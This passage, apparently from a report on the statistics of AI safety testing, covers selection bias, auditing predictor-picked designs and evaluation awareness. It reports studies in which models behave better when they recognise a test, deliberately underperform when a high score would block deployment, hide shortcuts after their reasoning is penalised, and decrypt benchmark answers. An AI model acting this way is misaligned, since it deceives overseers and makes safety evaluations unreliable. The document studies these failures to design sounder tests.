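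The method can also select nothing, either because every configuration would fail or because the evidence is too weak. The evidence weakens quickly as a configuration's designs become less like the held-out data. If type B made up only 1% of the held-out set in the example above, each B molecule would have a weight of 90, and the 5,000 measurements would provide only about as much evidence as 60 unweighted ones.

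Fannjiang and Park tested the method on the protein GB1, for which other researchers had measured the binding strength of all 160,000 variants at four sites. The menu had 101 configurations, each a different setting of one parameter. Each configuration picks the building block at each site independently with known probabilities, so the weights were known exactly. They trained the predictor on 5,000 variants, gave the method another 5,000 as held-out data, and set α to 10%. For every target they tried, the method selected a failing configuration in less than 10% of 500 repetitions. It selected a configuration in every repetition for a broad range of targets, but did so less often for the most ambitious ones.

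For most targets, relying on the predictions alone led to a failing configuration in every repetition, even though the predictor had been trained on all 10,000 variants. Calibrating the predictions on held-out data did no better, because it calibrated them for ordinary variants and not for the ones the algorithms searched for.

The RNA experiment was harder because the probabilities were unknown. The menu had 78 configurations, combining five design algorithms and their settings with three predictors. Fannjiang and Park derived the weights from a classifier trained to tell designs from the predictors' training sequences, which came from the same process as the held-out ones. For targets above 0.32, on a scale where the training sequences averaged 0.28, the method selected failing configurations more than 10% of the time, exceeding its promised limit. Those configurations usually missed the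 target only narrowly, and most of the alternative methods did worse. One very cautious forecasting method made fewer errors, but it selected nothing for targets above 0.37.

An AI developer could put training recipes or search settings on such a menu and use the harm rates of earlier designs as held-out data. The weights would almost certainly need to be estimated, so the RNA experiment is the better guide to what would happen. The guarantee applies to the average design that a configuration produces. If the developer builds only the design with the best prediction, that prediction will again tend to be too optimistic because of the optimizer's curse.

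### Predictions propose, real tests certify

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study that last case, in which a predictor screens many candidates and the search keeps the top one. They start with an extreme version of the blind spot described earlier. Half of 1,000 candidates have a true quality of 1, and the other half have a true quality of 0. A predictor scores them all correctly except one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. The predictor explains 99.5% of the variation in quality, but the search keeps the worthless candidate because it has the highest score.

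They also bound the winner's optimism. If the predictor's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected optimism from screening N candidates is at most 2σ√(ln N), whether or not the errors are independent. For equally good candidates with independent normal errors, it is at least 0.63σ times the normal quantile at 1 − 1/N, which grows at the same rate. For 1,000 such candidates, the bounds are 2.0σ and 5.3σ, and the exact value is 3.24σ. Screening a million candidates instead of a thousand raises the upper bound by only 41%, but the optimism keeps growing as more candidates are screened.

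Their remedy is a division of labour. Predictions may decide what to try next, and may even serve as training data for the predictor, but only real tests may decide which candidates to rule out, when to stop and what to report. The proof imagines that each candidate comes with a stack of random errors, fixed in advance, for its first real test, its second and so on. After k tests of a candidate, the search puts a margin of

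σ√((2/k) ln(π²Nk²/(3δ)))

around the candidate's average result, where σ is now the noise in one real test. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that any candidate's margin is ever too small is at most δ. This is a fact about the stacks. The predictor can influence which stack the search draws from next, but it cannot change what is in them. As long as all the margins hold, a candidate whose lower limit exceeds every rival's upper limit really is the best, and the search never rules out the best one. A predictor built to deceive could waste real tests, but the chance of a false certificate would still be at most δ.

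The search can therefore count its own real tests towards the certificate, although Eckman and Henderson showed that doing so is unsafe with ordinary selection procedures. The certificate must cover every candidate in a fixed pool and every possible stopping time, so it requires more trials. With 1,000 candidates and yes-or-no outcomes, a margin of 2 percentage points takes about 40,000 trials of a design, compared with 4,600 for one design on a fresh test of fixed length.

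Ma and Zhao also construct an example in which a search that breaks the rule fails. The predictor ranks the worse of two candidates higher. The search records each prediction as if it were a measurement, so repeated copies of the same predictions shrink the margins around the wrong values. Eventually the search certifies the worse candidate without running any real tests. Ma and Zhao say explicitly that their result doesn't rule out methods such as prediction-powered inference, in which real outcomes correct the predictions.

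### Testing the winners of repeated searches

A developer who wants to know whether a predictor's winners can be trusted might check it on random candidates. Let p be the share of candidates that the predictor overrates by more than some tolerance. In a pool of N random candidates, the winner is one of these with a probability of up to

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each candidate has a 0.1% chance of being overrated by the predictions, a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated candidate, which could then be selected as the winner. To guarantee that at most 1% of winners are overrated, a random check would have to show that the chance per candidate is below 0.001%. That takes about 300,000 real tests, even if none of them finds an overrated candidate.

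Alternatively, the developer can repeat the search, each time drawing a new pool, using the predictor to pick a winner, and running a real test on that winner only. Each round directly checks whether the search picks an overrated design, so about 300 rounds without an overrated winner are enough for the same guarantee with 95% confidence. In the earlier example, the predictor had a blind spot for five designs in a thousand. A check of 100 random designs usually misses all of them, but the winners of five repeated searches would nearly always include a design from the blind spot.

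The original running example shows the same contrast, even though it has no blind spot. In that example, 16% of random designs are more than one percentage point worse than their scores, compared with about 96% of winners. By auditing enough winners, the developer would find that 95% of them are at most 3.5 points worse than their scores. For a winner that scores 0.42%, this gives an upper limit of 3.9%. The exact Bayesian limit is the same, but the developer gets this one without assuming anything about the predictor's errors.

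These audits measure how far winners fall short of their predictions, but not whether the pool contained something better, which takes far more testing to find out. Ma and Zhao address that question by comparing one fresh random candidate with the winner of a separate pool, which requires two real tests per round. Let q be the probability that the fresh candidate is better by more than a margin ε. In a search of N candidates, any candidate that beats the winner by more than ε was not itself selected, so the winner would be the same without it. That candidate is therefore like a fresh draw compared with the winner of the other N − 1. The probability that the search misses such a candidate is at most Nq, the sum of the probabilities for all N candidates.

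To get this below 10% for pools of 100, the developer has to show that q is below 0.1%, which takes at least 5,990 real tests. Ma and Zhao prove that any audit needs a number of tests that grows at least in proportion to N, although their lower bound for this case is only about 110 tests. The audit's bound on the miss rate can also be too high, because a fresh candidate sometimes beats the winner even when the predictor is perfect. On an artificial problem with many near-ties at the top, the bound stayed at about 73% for a perfect predictor, whose true miss rate is zero. A developer who only has to show that the winner is safe enough can skip this second question.

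### How the audits performed

Ma and Zhao used three problems for which they knew every candidate's true quality. Two were searches for the best settings of small machine-learning models, with 1,152 and 576 candidates. The third was NAS-Bench-201, a public table of 15,625 neural networks and their accuracy on image classification. They trained 432 predictors of six types. Half learned only from below-average candidates, as happens when a search looks for something better than anything in the data.

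For each predictor, Ma and Zhao measured how much quality its picks from pools of 100 lost compared with the best candidate in the pool. They then checked which statistic ranked the predictors correctly by this loss. The audit statistic q had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the loss, depending on the problem and the training data. The share of variation explained, the usual measure of accuracy, had correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. The comparison favors q because measuring it with thousands of simulated searches comes close to measuring the loss itself, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. With 120 rounds, which might be practical in a real project, q's correlations were 0.80 to 0.94, still higher than those of the usual measure in every case.

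The developer has to audit the exact predictor that the search will use, because predictors made with the same recipe can perform very differently in a search. Two such predictors overrated similar shares of random candidates, 24.7% and 25.2%. But in searches of 1,000 candidates, those using the first predictor never picked an overrated winner, while those using the second always did.

Another form of the audit sets a floor for the quality of future winners. The developer tests 120 winners and uses the twelfth-worst result as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will fall below it. In 16 comparisons, at most 15% of winners fell below this floor. A standard method also aimed for 20% but calibrated its floor on 120 random candidates, and up to 99% of winners fell below it.

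Screening with an audited predictor also reduced the number of real tests needed. On NAS-Bench-201, finding a network in the top 1% by testing random candidates takes about 100 real tests. Letting a predictor choose the best candidate from each pool of 100, and testing only those picks, took about four, a 25-fold reduction. These figures exclude the 200 tests used to train the predictor and the 120 used to audit it. If the developer spreads those tests over 100 successful designs, the reduction is 14-fold, and over 25 designs it is sixfold. For a single design, using the predictor would more than triple the number of real tests. Ma and Zhao also point out that random testing is a weak baseline, and that a search that learned from its real tests would close part of the gap.

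Predictions can reduce the number of real tests needed to find a good design, but Ma and Zhao prove that they can't reduce the number needed to certify the best design on a fixed list unless the candidates share some known structure. On the 1,152-candidate problem with noisy tests, certifying a nearly optimal candidate took an average of 480,555 real tests.

The audit result holds for one fixed predictor and one way of generating candidates. Retraining the predictor voids the result, and a developer can't renew it using the predictor's own output. Ma and Zhao changed the task after the audit, so that the networks had to classify different images, and a new audit of 120 tests gave a valid floor in all 24 cases. When they added weaker networks to the pools, the old floors withstood a larger shift than the theory guaranteed, and broke their 20% limit only after about a fifth of the distribution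 had changed. A developer usually can't measure such a shift, so it is safer to repeat the audit whenever something changes.

### What AI agents would require

Ma and Zhao studied small problems, and each real test was a lookup in a finished table. Their theory extends to choosing among a fixed set of AI agents, where each real test is a complete run of an agent on a task. It doesn't yet cover cases where an error is trusted and then feeds into an agent's later training.

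The cost of an audit depends on how the designs differ. If they are different prompts, tools and filters around one trained model, the developer can build a winner in minutes. Auditing 300 winners with 1,000 trials each takes 300,000 trials, which is a lot but feasible for short tasks. If the designs are training recipes, every round needs a training run. Showing that at most 5% of winners are overrated takes at least 59 runs, and showing that at most 1% are takes at least 299. Few developers could afford that many runs except with small models, and the results may not hold for large ones.

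The real tests would also be noisy. With 1,000 trials, a harm rate near 2.7% has a standard error of half a percentage point. Adjusting for that much noise with Ma and Zhao's method would raise a ceiling on winners' harm rates by about 1.2 percentage points. It would also weaken the guarantee, allowing up to 25% of future winners to exceed the ceiling instead of 20%.

The developer must also be able to restart the search from scratch. The proofs assume that every round draws its pool independently from the same source. An automated search that carries over information about what worked in earlier rounds violates this assumption, so the developer would have to wipe its memory and rerun it in full for every round. The developer must also be able to build and run the winners safely, including the ones that turn out to be much more harmful than predicted.

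These conditions suit a company that searches for new prompts or filters every week with the same predictor. A company that trains one large model a year gains little from the audit, because it will build the winning design anyway and can use its real trials to test it.

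## Testing an AI system that may recognise the test

Every calculation so far assumes that a design behaves in the final test as it will in use. This may not hold for a language model, which can pick up signs that someone is testing it and may then act differently. Researchers call the ability to pick up these signs evaluation awareness. Fresh items protect against errors that influenced the choice of design, but they don't solve this problem, because a model that recognises one artificial task as a test will probably recognise others like it, however many are added.

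### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Let t be a design's harm rate when it takes a situation for a test, and u its harm rate when it takes the situation for real use. Suppose it recognises a share d of the test trials and mistakes a share f of real tasks for tests. Then

test rate = d·t + (1 − d)·u,

deployment rate = f·t + (1 − f)·u,

and the deployment rate exceeds the test rate by (d − f)(u − t).

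A hypothetical design recognises 90% of test trials and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. It does harm in 1% of cases when it believes it is being tested and in 8% otherwise. Its harm rate is therefore 1.7% in testing and about 7.7% in deployment. The table shows what happens if the requirement is a harm rate below 5%.

| Trials | Average number of harms | Typical 95% upper limit | Chance of passing |
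|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 2.5% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 1,700 | 1.8% | nearly 100% |

The design should fail. If it behaved in the test as it does in deployment, it would pass the 59-trial test less than 1% of the time. But it behaves differently in the test, and a larger test makes a false pass more likely because the interval narrows around 1.7%.

A developer who knew d could still set a limit on u. The unrecognised trials alone contribute (1 − d)u to the test rate, so u is at most the test rate divided by 1 − d. If the design recognises 99% of test trials, a 5% limit in deployment requires a test rate below 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 harm-free trials instead of 59. If it recognises them all, the test sets no limit on u. The calculation also assumes that the unrecognised trials are otherwise typical, which is doubtful.

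### How a search can favour the trait

Suppose that, in the running example, the developer measures all 1,000 designs perfectly, but each design's harm rate in tests differs from its rate in deployment. Like the predictor's errors, these gaps average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 point, and are unrelated to the deployment rates. The design with the lowest test rate then averages 0.42% in tests and 2.71% in deployment, as before. In the original example, fresh trials of the winner would reveal the 2.71%, but here they would give 0.42% again because the design itself behaves differently in tests. Audits of earlier winners would not detect the gap either if they used the same kind of test.

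Training is also a search, and some evidence suggests that it encourages models to think about tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training that rewarded only capability and came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model stated that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during that stage, although the training included no alignment tests. The model also did more "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this increase, because it also occurred in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

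This supports only half of the argument. The model thought about tests more often, but it did not behave better in them, and in many scenarios its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased. Later safety training can make the model behave better in tests by rewarding good behaviour in situations it recognises.

The changes in o3 between that stage and its release are hard to interpret. In a scenario where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped stating its reasoning about the test. In another scenario, where the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of runs, and metagaming rose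 from 23.5% to 54.5%. A developer who had tested only with the log scenario would have seen near-complete success and missed the rise in underperformance.

These scenarios come from a 2025 stress test by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and OpenAI. It examined training against scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The rate of covert actions changed when the researchers added statements about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them.

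### How much awareness changes behaviour

Later studies differ on the size of the effect and even its direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, so t was higher than u and the tests made the models look more dangerous than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

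The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A design could therefore rank higher in a search by guessing the purpose of the tests more accurately, without behaving any differently on real tasks.

A small experiment found the more dangerous effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If a safety test resembled the runs with the line and deployment resembled those without it, the test would show about a fifth of Fable 5.2's real cheating rate.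 The result is tentative because it comes from adding one line to the prompt of one environment.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In one study, researchers changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, and the size and direction of the resulting change in safety-relevant behaviour varied between models. In another, adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A developer therefore cannot apply a correction measured on another model and has to measure the gap for the frozen design.

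### What the reported rates mean

Most current models can tell tests from real use fairly well when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. It scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. According to a research lab cited in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

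The scores depend on how the researchers ask. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the difference between some of the models. The scores also depend on which real transcripts are used, because all the models rated conversations written by Claude as less test-like than those written by other systems. Answers to a direct question measure what a model can recognise when prompted, provided it answers honestly. A model may seldom consider the matter unprompted.

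AI companies also report how often awareness appears during their own audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic describes the model's safety tests. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this shape a choice. It found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The objection is sound, because the 43% helps estimate d but not u − t, and correcting a measured harm rate requires both.

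Rates of stated awareness are even harder to use. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention them less often. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied both recognition and mention in six open-weight models. A simple classifier could separate test prompts from real conversations using the models' internal activity, although differences in topic and style may have helped it. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions the test can therefore leave runs in which it recognised the test without saying so.

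Researchers are also trying to make tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. This suggests that test designers should first choose a task somebody might really want done, and then add realistic detail. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing descriptions of specific tests from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam acknowledges that the case for this is mainly conceptual so far.

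### Tests built from real use

A more direct approach is to start from tasks that real users have set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The candidate model then wrote the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was in use, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

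To check whether this method avoids evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. The table also shows how often the model's reasoning included metagaming.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Conventional tests, lowest to highest | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76% |

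The conventional tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised them mostly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. In the simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue an older model's conversations and might notice the difference, so the simulation may match real deployment less closely when a developer tests a new model, which is the case that matters to the developer.

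The forecasts were useful but not accurate enough to certify a design. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For disallowed content alone, it was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts covering only such content. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous release did about as well overall. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been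 about 2.5-fold.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an untested agent act on live systems to see whether it does damage would also be reckless. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's staff. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the matching code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only network services.

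Real conversations also rarely contain situations in which a rare disaster could happen. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The developer therefore still needs artificial tests for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The developer must keep the real conversations out of both the search and training.

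### New environments and a staged release

Artificial tests are more informative if they differ in kind from those used in development. A developer who built the design with ten simulated workplaces should reserve others with different tools, tasks and incentives to misbehave, not just new prompts for the same ten. For a claim about unfamiliar environments, each environment counts as one trial, however many times the design runs in it. If a design behaves well in five environments drawn at random from those the claim covers, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of covered environments where it would misbehave is still 45%. To bring that limit below 5%, the design would have to behave well in all of 59 randomly drawn environments.

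Past incidents are a good source of realistic test environments. In 2026, OpenAI described how, after several incidents, it paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks and then built tests from the failures. Improvements on these tests carried over to real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers keep turning the failures they catch into tests and then optimise against them, they may keep selecting for models that reason about oversight. Tests used this way are part of development, so the developer should reserve some incidents for the final test.

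When a test reveals harm, its relevance to deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in use and whether the model would behave the same way there, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2026). A developer can investigate the second question by comparing matched decisions from tests and real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This comparison requires a version of the design that is already in use, or a limited release.

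In a limited release, the trials are real tasks. Suppose the developer in the first example releases the design to a small group and has experts judge 500 randomly chosen conversations. At the test rate of 1.7%, the experts would be expected to find 8 or 9 harms, but they would actually find 38 on average. For a 5% limit, the pass rule allows at most 16, so the design would almost certainly fail before it reached most users. The first users would bear those harms, which is acceptable only if they are minor or reversible. The developer should set the size of each stage and the rule for stopping before the release, and should keep monitoring afterwards because later users will bring different tasks.

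Monitoring doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a model might behave well only where it believes someone is checking. The developer would then learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. That low rate is reassuring, but it covers only metagaming that appeared in the model's written reasoning.

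### Who should hold the tests

A developer who writes, runs and grades the final test can spoil it in many ways. Staff who know the test items may unintentionally steer the design search towards them, and a company with a launch date has a reason to rerun a disappointing test. An outside evaluator with private items removes some of these risks. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends standard arrangements that give independent evaluators meaningful access to models.

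Answers to public tests leak even without bad intentions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a web-research benchmark in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Such answers also reach the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can find them while searching.

The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%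 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences this large help someone choose between models. The results are weaker evidence of how often any one model cheats, because even a model that never cheated in 11 randomly chosen environments might cheat in up to 24% of similar ones.

Private test items can also be easy to recognise. Two of the conventional tests that Williams and colleagues used were private to OpenAI, yet GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% and 99.5% of their transcripts as tests. Keeping items private stops a model from learning the answers beforehand, but the model may still recognise the test. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a measure of evaluation awareness alongside every safety result. An outside evaluator could do this without access to the model's internals.

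Keeping the test items secret is also difficult, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's own service sends the developer the text of every item. A contract can forbid the developer to store the items or train on them, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply or run the model on separate machines. Published scores reveal much less about the items, provided the developer gets only one score per release and cannot query the test while searching for a design.

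Outsiders' greatest disadvantage is a lack of realistic material. Companies can't usually share private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the simulation method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The method's forecasts of real misbehaviour were off by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error in detecting concealed uncertainty.

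The evaluator could set the claim to be tested, draw the random sample of recent conversations and control the grading, while the conversations stay on the developer's machines. The evaluator must also be free to report that a test was inconclusive. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment. The model's responses frequently included statements that it was being tested, so the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

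## What to do when the chosen design fails

A design that fails its final test may still be acceptable. In the earlier example of 10,000 trials split evenly between the search and the final test, roughly two in five of the winners that fail meet the 5% limit. Rerunning the test until the design passes doesn't solve this, because a design with a harm rate of exactly 5% has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. The developer can instead stop, test the next candidate, repair the design or search again, and each choice affects the remaining evidence differently.

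### Four responses to a failure

Stopping keeps any unopened test items fresh for a later project. It is also the safest response to signs of deliberate deception. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 overview of arguments about training AI systems on the signals developers use to check them, is fairly open to training away sloppy work and cheating. But it says developers who catch a system scheming should probably just not deploy it.

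The next candidate is usually almost as good. In the running example of 1,000 designs, the runner-up's true harm rate averages 2.9%, compared with 2.7% for the winner. If the developer fixed the ranking before the test, the test did not influence the choice of runner-up, so new trials of the runner-up are fresh evidence. But if the winner failed because of a flaw that selection missed, the runner-up may share it. In the variant with a blind spot for five very harmful designs, when one of the five wins, the runner-up is another of them about six times in ten.

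A repair creates a new design and turns the failed test into development data, because the developer uses the failures to decide what to change. Suppose a design does harm in 300 of 5,000 trials, and the developer writes a filter after reading those 300 transcripts. The filter blocks half of the harms in those transcripts but only a tenth of the harms on new tasks. If the developer reruns the old tasks, the harm rate drops from 6% to 3%, and the repaired design passes easily. Its harm rate on new tasks is 5.4%, so it would almost certainly fail a fresh test of the same size.

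Searching again makes the most use of the failure, because the developer can add the failed winner's real harm rate to the predictor's training data. This rate is especially informative because it shows an error that the search exploited. The trials that measured this rate then influence the next choice, so the next winner needs a new final test. Without a change to the predictor or the candidates, a new search is likely to end in a similar mistake.

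### Discarding failures or training against the test

A developer who detects a fault in a model can either discard the model or train the fault out. In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that these two responses have very different effects, even though both use the same test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts his example, in which a developer has a list of training ideas and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

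Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, and 9 of those pass too. If the developer discards every failure and draws another idea at random, a model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In terms of odds,

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (1/9) × (0.9/0.1) = 1.

Suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass. Training may then find that small change instead of making the model aligned. If every model learns to pass, passing is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that a model is aligned is still 10%.

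A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%. Of the 18 models that pass the first test, about 8 aligned ones and 1 misaligned one would also pass the second. The developer would have to train 11 models on average to find one that passes both tests, compared with about 6 for one test. As with predictors, the benefit is smaller if the errors are correlated. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance of alignment is only 64%.

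The benefit of discarding failed designs also depends on the starting odds. MacDermott grants that if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only 2%. A model would have to pass seven independent tests of that strength to be more likely aligned than not.

One objection to trying new ideas until one passes is that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 20% of ideas work, or hard, in which case none do. An idea picked at random then has a 10% chance of working, and a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure makes it more likely that alignment is hard. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only a 21% chance of being aligned. A developer who keeps picking ideas at random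 until a model passes ends up with an aligned model 35% of the time, because in the hard case every model that passes is misaligned.

Critics also dispute the distinction between training and validation. Developers usually look at which ideas scored well and try similar ones rather than drawing ideas at random, so the validation test guides the search, though much less directly than a training penalty does. MacDermott accepts this but thinks that validation in practice is still closer to drawing ideas at random than to training.

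Training on a test can also improve the models. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% from discarding failures. However, a developer who has only that test can't tell whether the share rose to 60% or stayed at 10%, because the models pass in both cases. Finding out requires another test that wasn't used in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore suggests using some of the available tests for training and others for evaluation, and choosing them so that their blind spots overlap as little as possible.

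### Why retries can be both harmless and dangerous

In MacDermott's example, a model that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. Yet a developer who tests m bad designs, each with a chance α of a false pass, will see at least one pass with probability

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

With α at 5%, the chance that at least one bad design passes is 40% for ten bad designs and 90% for 45. The table shows how both statements are true when the developer in the example stops at the first pass.

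| Attempts allowed | No model passes | An aligned model passes | A misaligned model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In every row, half of the models that pass are aligned. Extra attempts make it less likely that no model passes, but they raise the chances of deploying an aligned model and a misaligned one by the same amount. The ratio between the last two columns therefore stays the same, and this ratio is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model that passed. A regulator who wants to limit how often misaligned models reach the public should look at the last column, which rises from 9% to 50%.

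The ratio of bad designs to good ones among those that pass stays constant only if every attempt is an independent draw from the same list and faces the same pass rule. If a company relaxes the rule after several failures, it admits more bad designs for each good one. Learning from the failures also changes the ratio, for better or worse.

For instance, a failure may show that half of the ideas on the list could never have worked. If the developer drops those, 20% of the remaining ideas produce aligned models, and the chance of alignment after a pass rises to 69%. Repairing the failed models may instead lower that chance. In the example, 81 of the 90 misaligned models fail. Suppose the developer repairs all 81, and the repair fixes 10, hides the fault from the test in 30 and does nothing for the rest. The first two groups then pass the test, but only a quarter of those 40 models are aligned.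 If the developer had kept an independent test with the same 90% accuracy in reserve, 9 of the fixed models and 3 of those with hidden faults would pass it, so three quarters of the models that passed would be aligned.

### Repairs that hide the fault

Google reported a case of this kind in October 2026. During a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. A shortcut here means a way to earn a good grade without properly doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

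If shortcuts became 26% more common during training, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning rose from 11 to 46. A developer who judged the training only by the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement.

In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

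A test that relies on a model's reasoning may be weaker than its developer knows even without such a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody could have known this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

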